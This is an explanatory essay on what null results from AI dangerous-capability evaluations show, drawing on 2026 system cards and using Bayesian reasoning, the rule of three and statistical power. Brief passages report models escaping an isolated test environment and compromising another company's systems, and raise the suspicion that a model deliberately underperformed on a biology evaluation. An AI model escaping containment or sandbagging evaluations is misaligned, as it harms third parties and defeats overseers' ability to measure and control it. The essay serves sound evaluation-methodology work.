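# Reporting AI capability evaluations that find no danger: what a negative result shows and how to state the remaining uncertainty

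## What does it mean to say that a capability test found no danger?

Before releasing a new AI model, developers usually test whether it could contribute to severe harm, for instance by helping someone make a biological weapon or break into computer systems. These tests, called capability evaluations, measure what a model can do, not what it tends to do or what its safeguards allow users to do with it. Many end in a null result, meaning that the model did not show the capability at the level that would count as dangerous. Developers then publish a sentence or two about the result, and it is often hard to tell from this how much the test established.

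Anthropic published a null result on September 22, 2026, when it released Claude Opus 5.5. Its safety policy describes two levels of help with chemical and biological weapons. A model at the CB-1 level can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known kinds of weapons. A model at the CB-2 level can stand in for a world-leading specialist, so that a well-funded team could develop a new kind of weapon without recruiting one. In its *System Card* (2026), which describes the model's tests and their results, Anthropic treats Opus 5.5 as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities.

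The null result for Opus 5.5, "not CB-2", rests on a comparison with an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5.1, rather than on a score of zero. Anthropic found that Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and had not overcome several weaknesses that, in the company's judgement, ruled out CB-2 for the earlier model. The Mythos 5.1 system card lists these as weak original ideas, poor strategic judgement, a poor sense of how confident to be on technical points, and mistakes that take real expertise to catch. Anthropic still released Opus 5.5 with the expanded biological safeguards it applies to its strongest general-access models.

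### How a score becomes a sentence

Developers run most of these evaluations themselves. Outside evaluators add tests on particular subjects, often quickly. METR (2026), an independent research organisation, had 10 business days of access to Opus 5.5 and used five tasks to help judge whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic. Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved it, and METR says it did not intend to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested the hacking skills of Claude Opus 5, a model from July 2026, on practice networks. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the biosecurity group got access to OpenAI's newest flagship model on October 26, sent preliminary findings four days later and delivered its final report on November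 13, four days before the model's release.

A test score becomes a finding only when compared with a capability threshold, a level of ability, set in advance in a developer's safety policy, at which the developer requires stronger safeguards. Thresholds such as CB-1 and CB-2 describe in words what people could do with a model, but tests mostly produce numbers, so someone has to judge how the scores relate to the threshold. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes three common methods in *Frontier Capability Assessments*. Testers can compare the new model with an older one whose risk they have already judged. They can identify a bottleneck, a skill without which the harm can't happen, and check that the model does not supply it. Or they can simulate a large part of the harmful project and see how far people get with and without the model. Anthropic combined the first two methods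 for Opus 5.5, reasoning that the model is little better than Mythos 5.1 and cannot replace expert judgement, which is the bottleneck.

Anthropic tests several versions of a model during training. Staff then use automated tests, trials with human participants and the work of outside experts to decide which thresholds the release candidate crosses, and they report the decision in the system card. On a separate schedule, Anthropic publishes a risk report that covers all its models and safeguards together.

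Claude Opus 5 shows how much judgement that route can involve. For its automated biology tests, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model gives levels of "notable capability" that the company had defined, and the scores the model reached:

| Test | Level that counts as notable | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Two long virology tasks | above 0.80 | 0.802 and 0.872 |
| Virology questions with images | 0.221, the average for experts | 0.59 |
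| Designing DNA that evades screening by synthesis companies | all 10 pathogens, on at least one screening method | 7 of 10 |
| Designing RNA sequences and predicting their function | 75th percentile of 57 human participants; a higher level at the best participant | passed the 75th percentile |
| Predicting whether altered virus shells will assemble | better than a standard protein model | passed |

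The model reached the notable level on every test except the DNA one, but Anthropic still concluded that it does not cross the CB-2 threshold. That is acceptable because the company describes the RNA and virus-shell tests, the two relevant to new weapons, as early indicators that are "necessary but insufficient". A high score on them therefore doesn't settle whether the model crosses the threshold.

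Anthropic settled the question with other evidence that Opus 5 was weaker than an existing model, Claude Mythos 5. In one small experiment, a model had 24 hours and $10,000 to design 30 proteins that would bind a muscle-regulating protein without binding a nearly identical related protein. Mythos 5 delivered all 30. An early version of Opus 5 tried twice. One run produced 17 unranked designs after dropping the requirement to avoid the related protein. The other produced no designs and output nothing in its last eight hours.

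Three runs are weak evidence for ranking two models, and Anthropic acknowledges that it has not run the experiment at scale. The inference also holds only if Mythos 5 is below CB-2. Because Opus 5 did not advance the frontier, Anthropic ran no expert red-teaming (attempts by specialists to draw dangerous help out of a model) and no trials with human participants. A null result of this kind depends on earlier null results, and ultimately on the models that people did test by hand. MCNAIR also notes how much the CB-2 finding depends on human-intensive evaluations in its outside review of the public evidence on Mythos 5.1.

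### Four claims about one test

Real collections of tests are too complicated for simple arithmetic, so this example is invented. An evaluator gives a model 20 attempts at a dangerous task, and it fails every time. Before testing, the evaluator defined "dangerous" as a true success rate of at least 5 percent per attempt. The true rate is the share of attempts that would succeed if the evaluator ran the task endlessly under the same conditions. The evaluator also estimated beforehand, based on similar models, that there was a 20 percent chance this one was dangerous.

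Four different sentences could now appear in a report:

1. The capability was not observed: the model failed all 20 attempts.
2. The model's success rate on the task is below a stated bound.
3. The model lacks the capability.
4. The model is safe to deploy.

Reports often move from one kind of claim to another without marking the change. The summary of the Opus 5.5 system card says of hacking, "We see no indication that it can develop novel offensive capabilities", which reports what testers observed. A few lines earlier, on biology, the company treats the model as lacking CB-2 capabilities and announces the safeguards for its release. A hurried reader will take all of this as one verdict.

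A model that succeeds in 5 percent of attempts over the long run will quite often fail 20 times in a row, so 20 failures alone do not show that its success rate is below 5 percent. To set an upper bound, the evaluator has to calculate the highest success rate compatible with the data at a stated confidence level. This calculation assumes that the attempts are independent, that the success rate stays constant, and that the grader would recognise a success.

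A bound, however tight, applies only to the prompts, tools and time limits used in the test. To claim that the model lacks the capability, the evaluator has to argue that better conditions would not have changed the outcome. That requires showing that the elicitation (the effort to draw out the model's best performance) was good enough and that the model was trying to succeed.

Refusals are the most obvious way for this to go wrong, because a model that declines a task gets the same score as one that can't do it. When Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1, refusals lowered its results on several of the biology tests, so for some scores the company used an earlier version without the training that makes the model decline harmful requests. SecureBio deals with refusals by leaving them out of its scores on knowledge tests. The test must also resemble the real-world task closely enough that failing the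 test predicts failing the task.

A claim that a model "lacks the capability" should also say whom the model can't help, and with what. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the same model creates very different risks in the hands of a novice, a trained expert and a state that already has laboratories. For example, a model can explain uranium enrichment but can't supply centrifuges. On this view, a test should specify the actor and what that actor already has, then measure how much closer the model brings them to causing the harm. Anthropic's CB-1 definition concerns people with something like an undergraduate science degree and its CB-2 definition concerns a well-resourced team, so a finding about one group does not carry over to the other.

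The last claim, that deployment is safe, does not follow from a model's inability, and a capable model may still be safe to deploy. A model that lacks the tested capability may still do lesser harm. Opus 5.5 falls short of CB-2, yet Anthropic treats it as able to help people with basic training make known weapons, which is still a serious harm. *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (CBS News, September 2026) reported that the company had blocked scientists who used its models "in ways that could support biological weapons development". A model can also cause harm that no user asked for, even before it is deployed. According to CSIS, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that models in an internal hacking test had escaped their isolated environment and compromised the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face.

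A capable model may be safe enough to deploy because of its safeguards. SecureBio tested several configurations of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, all built on the same underlying model. With the biological safeguards removed, the model scored 69.8 percent on a test of evading DNA-synthesis screening, but it refused every request in that test when the full production safeguards were in place.

The argument for release then depends on whether the safeguards hold, which must be tested separately. One early configuration refused only 2.1 percent of the requests with the separate filtering software switched off, whereas earlier OpenAI models, also with it off, had refused all of them. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated configuration that refused them all. A developer can set out the full argument as a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system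 is safe enough for a stated use.

Developers also have less need to determine whether a model has crossed a capability threshold when the matching safeguards are already in place, and Anthropic says it may spend less time on the question in that case. For example, it says it is "difficult to say with full confidence" whether a model passes the CB-1 threshold, and it treats its models as having passed to be safe. "Treated as CB-1" is therefore a decision about precautions rather than a measurement.

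### Degrees of belief

Any of these inferences can fail, so an evaluator who wants to say how likely danger is needs a credence, or degree of belief stated as a probability. In the invented test, the evaluator's credence that the model is dangerous is 20 percent before testing. Twenty failures should lower it. The size of the drop depends on how much more likely a harmless model is than a dangerous one to produce twenty failures, and on how much the evaluator trusts the test.

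A credence is useful to other people only if it is calibrated, meaning it matches how often such claims turn out true. Suppose an evaluator gives each of 50 models a 10 percent chance of being dangerous. The evaluator is calibrated at that level if about five of them prove dangerous, but 10 percent was too low if 15 do. A single model can't show whether the evaluator is calibrated, because even a well-judged 10 percent risk sometimes comes true. Weather forecasters can check their forecasts every day. Evaluators of AI models find out late, if at all, whether a model was dangerous, and a model that nobody has misused may still have had the capability.

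Anthropic's sentence on Opus 5.5 and CB-2 includes no probability, so two readers could fully accept it while one puts the probability at 1 percent and the other at 20 percent.

### Where null results still matter

For some dangers, capability tests no longer come back negative. OpenAI's safety policy sets a High threshold and, above it, a Critical one. In September 2026, according to InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026), the company's GPT-6 Astra found previously unknown vulnerabilities in a browser and in the core of an operating system, and built working attacks on them. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reported that OpenAI rated its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, which followed on November 17, Critical for cybersecurity and High for both biological and chemical capabilities and AI self-improvement,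 the ability to speed up AI research.

A null result is therefore still informative only for thresholds above the ones already reached. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has separate sets of tests for High and Critical biological capabilities, and only a null result at the Critical level would add new information. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who reviews system cards at length, doubts in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) that the model deserves a Critical rating for biology. But he is "not so confident" that it does not, partly out of concern that it may have underperformed on purpose.

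Anthropic's counterpart is the CB-2 threshold, and the company placed its newer Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, below it too. In one exercise, expert teams worked on a demanding biological scenario with the model, and no report from this or earlier rounds scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees with the decision but asks what higher number would have changed it. The invented test has such a number, 5 percent, but CB-2 is defined in words, so Anthropic's staff have to judge when a model fits it.

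## When does finding nothing count as evidence that nothing is there?

Twenty failures in twenty attempts should leave an evaluator at least somewhat less worried about a model than before. The common reply to null results, that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence, is therefore not strictly true.

Geologists were already using the saying "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" in the nineteenth century. Thomas Sheppard quoted it in 1895, in a dispute over whether glaciers had carried foreign boulders to England, and credited it to a fellow geologist, Dugald Bell. Two years later, Bell himself argued from missing evidence. Some geologists believed that the sea had once covered the land and that drifting ice had dropped such boulders. Bell replied that a sea that high would have left traces all over the country, and that the few traces found probably had another cause. Probability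 theory supports this kind of argument.

### Why a null result must lower the credence

Let H be the claim that a model is dangerous, and E the event that it succeeds at least once in the test. Before the test, the evaluator's credence in H is an average of what it would be after each outcome, weighted by how likely each outcome is:

P(H) = P(H | E) × P(E) + P(H | not E) × P(not E)

The upright bar means "given", so P(H | E) is the probability that the model is dangerous given that it succeeded. The evaluator's starting credence is a weighted average of the credence after a success and the credence after no success, so if a success would raise it, the lack of one must lower it. To be consistent, an evaluator who would be alarmed by a success must take at least some comfort from its absence. The exception is a test whose outcome the evaluator already knows for certain, because then there is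 nothing to average.

This argument gives the direction of the change but not its size, which depends on the likelihood ratio. For a null result, that is the probability of seeing no success if the model is dangerous, divided by the probability of seeing no success if it is harmless. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising credences, then takes a simple form:

odds after the test = odds before the test × likelihood ratio

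Odds are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. In the invented test, the prior credence of 20 percent corresponds to odds of 0.20 / 0.80, or 0.25. A model that succeeds in 5 percent of attempts fails all 20 with probability 0.95^20, or about 0.36. If a harmless model always fails, the likelihood ratio is 0.36 / 1. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives odds of 0.09, which correspond to a credence of about 8 percent.

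With the same probabilities, 200 out of 1,000 models like this one are dangerous and 800 are harmless. The test exposes 128 of the dangerous models and misses 72. All 800 harmless models fail every attempt, so 872 models produce a null result. Of those, 72 are dangerous, or about 8 percent.

The two likelihoods assume that a dangerous model succeeds on exactly 5 percent of attempts and that a harmless model never succeeds. A dangerous model might succeed far more often. At a 20 percent success rate, it would fail all 20 attempts in only about one test in 87, and the same null result would lower the credence to 0.3 percent. A model below the 5 percent threshold may also succeed occasionally. If harmless models have a 1 percent success rate, some of them will succeed at least once in 20 attempts, so the likelihood ratio rises to 0.44 and the credence ends near 10 percent instead of 8.

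How much a null result is worth therefore depends mainly on how likely the test was to expose a dangerous model. The following figures all start from a credence of 20 percent and assume that a harmless model always fails:

| Chance that the test exposes a dangerous model | Likelihood ratio of a null result | Credence after a null result |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.99 | 19.8% |
| 25% | 0.75 | 15.8% |
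| 64% (the invented test) | 0.36 | 8.2% |
| 95% | 0.05 | 1.2% |
| 99% | 0.01 | 0.25% |

In the top row, the evaluation would almost never detect a dangerous model, so finding nothing barely changes the probability that the model is dangerous. An evaluator could truthfully report this result in the same words as the result in the bottom row.

The probability assigned to danger before the test also matters. Someone who started at 50 percent would end at 26 percent after a negative result on the invented test. Two people can therefore agree on how strong the test's evidence is and still disagree about how likely the model is to be dangerous.

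### The argument from ignorance

Philosophers call this kind of inference the argument from ignorance, and logic textbooks list it among the fallacies. The stock example is "Ghosts exist, because nobody has proven that they don't." Douglas Walton, a philosopher of argumentation, held that such arguments work when we would have evidence of the claim if it were true. He used the example of a traveller who sees no mention of Hatfield in the timetable for the 13:00 from London to Newcastle and concludes that the train doesn't stop there. The conclusion is reasonable because the timetable lists every stop, so it would include Hatfield if the train stopped there.

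Walton's premise allows no exceptions, and few capability tests could meet it, since a dangerous model might fail a test by chance. Stephens (2011), in *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning*, replaces it with the weaker premise that the evidence is more probable if the claim is true than if it is false. If that holds, and the searcher is not already certain of the claim, looking for the evidence and failing to find it lowers the claim's probability.

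One of Stephens's examples is Donald Rumsfeld, the US defence secretary, who quoted the saying in 2002 about United Nations inspectors' failure to find weapons of mass destruction in Iraq. Stephens argues that if finding a suspicious warehouse would have made it more likely that Iraq had such weapons, then searching and finding no such warehouse made it less likely. He adds that this doesn't establish how much less likely, or what anyone should have believed given everything else they knew.

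Stephens also requires the searcher to take all relevant knowledge into account, and illustrates this with bear tracks. Fresh snow without tracks around a cabin is normally evidence that no bear has visited. But if the owner has a friend staying who likes to cover up bear tracks, clean snow is equally likely with or without a bear, so it is not evidence either way. Refusals make a negative result on a capability test uninformative in the same way.

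The saying does hold for someone who never looked. A person who stays indoors will see no tracks whether or not a bear came by, so the likelihood ratio is 1. Stephens gives the example of a drug whose side effects nobody has studied. The lack of reported side effects is then no evidence that the drug is safe. "We have no evidence that the model can do this" can likewise mean that evaluators searched thoroughly or that they never searched, and it is evidence about the danger only if they searched.

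In *Absence of Evidence and Evidence of Absence* (2009), the philosopher of science Elliott Sober focused on how strongly finding nothing counts as evidence. Biologists regard a fossil with features midway between two living species as evidence that the species share an ancestor. On Sober's analysis, the lack of such a fossil counts against a shared ancestor, but often only slightly, because few animals leave fossils and people have found few of those that exist.

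Finding something can be much stronger evidence than finding nothing. Suppose biologists would have a 2 percent chance of finding an intermediate fossil if two species share an ancestor, and a 1 percent chance if they don't. Finding one would double the odds of a shared ancestor, while finding none would lower the odds by only about 1 percent (0.98 / 0.99). Sober suggests that the saying survives because people see little harm in treating a very small difference as no difference.

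That habit is mostly harmless for a single weak test. It becomes a mistake when many weak tests together provide substantial evidence, or when someone uses the saying to dismiss a strong test.

Matthew Brewer, a philosopher of the earth sciences, thinks researchers should take even weak evidence of absence more seriously than this. His example is the debate over when the plates of the Earth's crust began to move. Blueschist, a rock that seems to form where one plate slides under another, is missing from the record before roughly a billion years ago. Some geologists conclude that plates did not move in that way earlier. Others reply that erosion, or a hotter Earth, destroyed the older rock. Nobody could confidently expect rock that old to survive, but Brewer argues that geologists should still treat its absence as evidence, because doing so makes them investigate what would have happened to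 it.

That is a good reason to do more research, but it doesn't change the likelihood ratio. Similarly, a null result from a weak capability evaluation may be a good reason to find out what the test can detect, but until someone does, it should hardly change our credence that the capability is absent.

### How people judge such arguments

Psychologists have tested whether people without training in probability weigh absences in roughly this way. *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance* (Oaksford and Hahn, 2004) starts by contrasting two arguments: that a drug is toxic because someone observed a toxic effect, and that a drug is not toxic because nobody observed one. Participants read short dialogues on two topics and judged arguments from positive evidence more convincing than arguments from negative evidence. Their judgments also depended on whether the claim rested on one study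 or 50, and on how strongly the listener in the dialogue already believed it.

Many ordinary tests miss real cases more often than they raise false alarms, and for these tests a positive result is stronger evidence than a negative one. The invented test is an extreme example. It never raises a false alarm, so one success would prove that the danger exists, while 20 failures leave an 8 percent chance that it does.

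Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir (2005), in *How Convinced Should We Be by Negative Evidence?*, repeated the work with 73 students and staff at Cardiff University. The participants read dialogues on four public issues, among them privatised transport and cloning. In each, one speaker offered another a reason to believe something, and participants rated from 0 to 10 how convinced the listener should now be. The researchers varied three things:

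| What varied | Stronger version | Average rating | Weaker version | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of evidence | positive | 4.53 | negative | 4.27 |
| Source | reliable, such as a research body | 5.58 | unreliable, such as passers-by on television | 3.21 |
| Listener's earlier belief | "fairly convinced" | 4.47 | "sort of" believed it | 4.32 |

All three differences were statistically significant and in the direction probability theory predicts. The source mattered about nine times as much as whether the evidence was positive or negative.

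A second experiment, with 72 undergraduates, looked at how complete the searched records were. The topics were a train timetable, a library catalogue, hospital notes and newspaper reports of a secret treaty. Hahn and colleagues included arguments that, like the one about ghosts, infer that something is true because no record denies it. Participants did not dismiss these arguments, rating them 3.36 on average. In the library case they rated them 6.16, compared with 4.0 for the more familiar argument that something is false because no record affirms it. The form of an argument from ignorance therefore doesn't determine how convincing people find it.

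*When Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence* (Hsu et al., 2017) reports a related pair of experiments testing the prediction that people read more into an absence when it is more surprising. Participants' judgements fitted that prediction.

These studies support the claim that people adjust their beliefs in the right direction. They provide little evidence about whether people adjust them far enough, because a rating of 4.27 out of 10 is not a probability and nobody in the Cardiff dialogues knew how sensitive a test was. Hahn and Oaksford (2006), in *A Normative Theory of Argument Strength*, argue that the ghost argument is weak because we doubt that any test could detect ghosts and because we thought ghosts unlikely to begin with. Readers of a capability report may have no comparable sense of what a virology test can detect.

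### When several tests share a blind spot

Developers usually run several tests for each danger, and several null results look like much stronger evidence than one. If a dangerous model's chance of going undetected by each test is independent of its results on the others, the likelihood ratios multiply. Two null results on the invented test give a combined ratio of 0.36 × 0.36, or 0.13, and five give 0.006.

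Tests of the same model are seldom independent in this sense. They may use the same prompts, tools or grading software, and whatever hides an ability from one test can hide it from all of them. Suppose that in one dangerous model in five, none of the tests can bring out the ability. The likelihood ratio after n clean tests is then 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.36ⁿ, which never falls below 0.2 however many tests the evaluator adds.

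| Clean tests of 20 attempts each | Credence if the tests are independent | Credence with the shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.2% | 10.8% |
| 2 | 3.1% | 7.0% |
| 5 | 0.15% | 4.9% |
| 10 | below 0.001% | 4.8% |

After five tests, an evaluator who overlooks the blind spot will estimate a probability of danger about 30 times too low, and five more tests of the same kind would provide almost no further evidence. But one null result from a different kind of test would lower the probability from 4.9 to 2.5 percent, if that test exposed half of all dangerous models, including half of those the earlier tests can't detect.

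Hahn, Harris and Corner (2009) found the same ceiling in a model of how far a person should believe a source that may be unreliable. The person starts out 50 percent sure of a claim and 60 percent sure that the source is reliable. The researchers then increased the strength of the source's message from a likelihood ratio of 2.25 to almost ten trillion. If the source had been fully reliable, belief would have approached certainty. With the doubtful source it levelled off, because even an overwhelming message can't remove doubt about the source. Doubt about a test method limits how much a null result can show for the same reason.

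They also mention the argument that a drug is safe because *The Lancet*, a medical journal, has reported 50 studies that found no side effects. This is far better than the argument about ghosts and sounds nearly conclusive. But if all 50 studies followed patients for a month, none of them could have revealed a harm that takes a year to appear.

Comparing models can also give their evaluations the same blind spot. Anthropic judged Claude Opus 5.5 largely by its similarity to Mythos 5.1, so a mistake about the older model would probably carry over to the newer one, and the second finding adds little support to the first.

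### Results that nobody reported

The traveller can rely on the timetable because the railway lists every stop. Hahn and colleagues describe a case where the information may be incomplete, in which the organiser of a staff picnic says that Smith "hasn't said that he's not coming". This means Smith is coming if everyone has replied, but it is worthless if nobody has replied yet. A reader of a system card likewise needs to know whether the developer has listed every test it ran or only some of them.

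Leaving out results can undo most of the value of a null result. Suppose a developer runs the invented test five times, each time with 20 fresh attempts, and publishes one clean run if it gets any. A dangerous model has an 89 percent chance of producing at least one clean run in five, so the likelihood ratio of the published result is 0.89. A reader who knows how the developer chose the run should lower the probability that the model is dangerous from 20 percent to only 18 percent. A reader who thinks it was the only run will lower it to 8 percent. If all five runs had been clean and the developer had said so, the probability would have fallen to 0.15 percent under the same assumptions.

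Sober discusses an example of such filtering from the physicist Arthur Eddington. Someone fishes in a lake with a net that can't hold anything shorter than ten inches, and every fish in the catch is longer than that. The catch would look the same if the lake were full of small fish, so it is no evidence that there are none.

Some filters still leave an observation informative. In another of Sober's cases, a prisoner faces a firing squad, hears the shots and finds himself still alive. He was much more likely to survive if the marksmen meant to miss, so his survival is evidence that they did, even though he could never have observed his own death.

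Suppose a developer runs a single test and would have withheld a bad result. Its readers could never have seen a report of failure, but the clean report keeps its full likelihood ratio of 0.36, because a dangerous model was less likely than a safe one to produce it. A reader who suspects selective reporting should therefore ask first how many tests the developer ran and how it chose which to publish.

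## How much danger can a given number of clean trials exclude?

Even when a developer reports every test it ran and the model failed all of them, the model may still succeed some of the time. A standard calculation gives the highest success rate that fits the data, and it doesn't require a prior probability of danger.

### The rule of three

If a model succeeds in a fraction p of attempts, and each attempt is independent of the others, it fails n times in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. The higher its success rate, the less likely a clean run becomes. To get an upper bound with 95 percent confidence, the evaluator finds the rate at which a clean run would happen only 5 percent of the time:

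(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 20 clean attempts, the bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/20), or about 14 percent. When p is small, the bound is roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and that of 1 − p is close to −p. Statisticians call this the rule of three. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) traces it to a 1983 article by James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand in the medical journal *JAMA*, "If nothing goes wrong, is everything all right?" By this rule, 300 attempts without a success give a bound of 1 percent.

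Twenty clean attempts therefore cannot rule out rates from 5 percent, the level that counts as dangerous in the invented test, up to 14 percent. Lowering the bound below 5 percent takes 59 clean attempts, below 1 percent takes 299, and below 0.1 percent takes 2,995, so each tenfold reduction requires about ten times as many attempts.

The 95 percent means that if evaluators used this method on many tests, the true rate would lie above the bound in at most 5 percent of them. It does not mean that this particular model's rate has a 95 percent chance of being below 14 percent, because that chance also depends on how likely a high rate was before the test.

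Evaluators who use the most common formula for error bars will get a very different answer. That formula estimates the uncertainty from the observed success rate, so after 20 failures it gives an interval from 0 to 0 percent, as if the test had proved that the model never succeeds. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests with 3 to 100 questions, for which they knew the true success rates. Even with 100 questions, the common formula's 95 percent intervals contained the true rate only 92.5 percent of the time. Other methods give these results for the invented test:

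| Method | Upper end of the 95% interval after 0 successes in 20 |
|---|---|
| Common formula | 0% |
| Wilson interval | 16.1% |
| Bayesian interval, all rates equally likely beforehand | 16.1% |
| Clopper–Pearson ("exact") interval | 16.8% |

These figures are higher than 14 percent because a two-sided interval allows only a 2.5 percent chance of error at each end. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson or Bayesian interval and consider Clopper–Pearson too cautious. But their simulations drew true success rates evenly from 0 to 100 percent, and only low rates matter after a null result. The one-sided Wilson bound for the invented test is 12 percent, and a model with that success rate would still have about an 8 percent chance of failing all 20 trials. The formula at the start of this section is the one-sided Clopper–Pearson bound, which keeps that risk at 5 percent, so it is the better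 choice for a safety claim.

### People who keep trying

Even when the success rate per attempt is low, someone who can retry many times can have a high chance of succeeding at least once. At a true rate of 5 percent, that chance is 1 − 0.95^50, or 92 percent, over 50 attempts.

| True success rate | 1 attempt | 50 attempts | 500 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 92% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 1% | 39% | 99% |
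| 0.1% | 0.1% | 5% | 39% |

To show that someone with 50 attempts has at most a 5 percent chance of succeeding at least once, an evaluator would have to lower the upper bound on the per-attempt success rate to about 0.1 percent, which takes about 2,900 clean trials.

How many attempts a person can make depends on the task. A hacker can often see at once whether an attack has worked and run the next one within minutes. Someone following a model's laboratory instructions may spend weeks and a lot of money before finding out that the instructions were wrong. A threshold of 5 percent per attempt could therefore be reasonable for laboratory work but far too high for hacking.

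*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of repeated sampling on five small open models, using 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each request once, always choosing the most likely next word, 1.6 percent of its answers were harmful. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74 percent of the requests. An automated judge graded the answers, and even rare grading mistakes add up over so many samples. Such mistakes probably don't explain most of the increase, because the same judge found harmful answers from another model, Olmo-3-7B, to only 18 percent of requests. The experiment tested whether models would comply rather than whether they could, but in both cases repeated attempts make a rare result more likely to appear at least once.

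### Rates too low for a benchmark

Kaur calculates how much a clean run should change an evaluator's mind, using the likelihood ratio. In the invented test, the alternative to a dangerous model was one that never succeeds. Kaur instead compares a harm rate p with half that rate, because safety reports commonly claim improvements of that size. The likelihood ratio of a clean run of n prompts is then

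[(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]^n

AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If p is 0.1 percent, a clean run on it has a likelihood ratio of 0.77, which is weak evidence.

The rarer the harm, the less a clean run shows, because both hypotheses then predict that the test will find nothing. Kaur turns the formula around to find how many independent prompts an evaluator needs:

| What a clean run should achieve | Harm rate 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
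|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the odds of the higher rate | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| Give a model with this harm rate less than a 5% chance of passing | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| Cut the odds tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Cut the odds a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

The eight public test suites that Kaur examined have at most 2,100 prompts. That is enough for every row at a harm rate of 1 in 100, but for no row at 1 in 10,000. If evaluators can run at most 100,000 prompts, a clean run can't halve the odds once the harm rate is below roughly 1 in 72,000. Kaur concludes that evaluators should stop asking for larger benchmarks for such rare harms and use other kinds of evidence.

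Kaur assumed the harm rates in these calculations and does not claim that any particular chemical or biological danger falls below the limit. Nobody has measured the rate for most such dangers. An evaluator can still use the table by choosing the lowest rate that would be unacceptable and reading off how many prompts the test needs.

How far the odds of danger should fall depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Suppose releasing a dangerous model is 100 times as bad as delaying a harmless one. Under Kaur's rule, the developer should then release the model only once the odds of danger are at most 1 to 100. The odds in the invented test start at 0.25, so lowering them to 0.01 requires a likelihood ratio of 0.04. That takes 63 clean attempts if harmless models never succeed, and 124 if they succeed 2.5 percent of the time.

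Kaur also finds that a clean run can be stronger evidence than a single harmful output. When comparing two possible harm rates, one half the other, on a benchmark of 520 prompts, this happens if the higher rate exceeds about 0.13 percent. If the higher rate is 1 percent, an evaluator would expect about five harmful outputs at that rate and between two and three at the lower one. Seeing none cuts the odds of the higher rate relative to the lower by a factor of 14.

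Seeing one harmful output cuts the odds by a factor of 7, because one is fewer than expected under either hypothesis. In this example, that result is therefore reassuring, but a clean run is more so. At a rate of 0.1 percent, one harmful output raises the odds by about half, while a clean run lowers them by about a quarter.

These comparisons concern how often a model produces harm. For a capability that could cause a catastrophe with a single use, evaluators usually need to know whether the model can produce the harmful output at all. One reproducible success nearly settles that question, but a clean run provides very little evidence that the model can't.

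A test needs far fewer trials if it separates dangerous models from harmless ones more sharply. Kaur gives the example of a red-teaming campaign that would succeed 90 percent of the time against a dangerous model and 10 percent of the time against an acceptable one. If one such campaign fails, the likelihood ratio is 0.11. A benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts to match that at a harm rate of 0.1 percent.

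The 90 and 10 percent are illustrations, and estimating the 90 percent requires a positive control, a model known to have the capability. The whole campaign also counts as one trial, because an expert who tries a hundred prompts, adapting each to the last reply, has not run a hundred independent tests.

### Designing a test that can support "no"

*When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) treats a negative finding as a claim that needs its own statistical test. The evaluator starts by assuming that the model's success rate is at or above the safety threshold, and can conclude that the rate is lower only if the model succeeds so rarely that this assumption becomes implausible.

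At the usual 5 percent significance level, the invented test could never support that conclusion. Even its best possible result, zero successes, would occur 36 percent of the time if the true success rate were 5 percent. The evaluator could have calculated this before running the test.

Fifty-nine attempts are enough to exclude a 5 percent success rate, but only if the model fails every one. A harmless model that succeeds 1 percent of the time would fail all 59 in just 55 percent of tests. This is the test's statistical power, the chance that it excludes a 5 percent rate when the true rate is lower. With 181 attempts, the evaluator can allow up to four successes and still exclude a 5 percent rate, and the power rises to 96 percent. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their methods to published evaluations and found that several widely cited negative findings had too little power at the thresholds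 implied by the accompanying policy claims.

Low statistical power is an even bigger problem when an evaluator compares two models. Kaur estimates that detecting a fall in the harm rate from 1 to 0.5 percent, with 80 percent power, takes about 3,700 prompts for each model. AdvBench has 23 percent power for this comparison. If a test of AdvBench's size finds no significant difference between a new model and an older one, the new model could still have twice the older one's harm rate.

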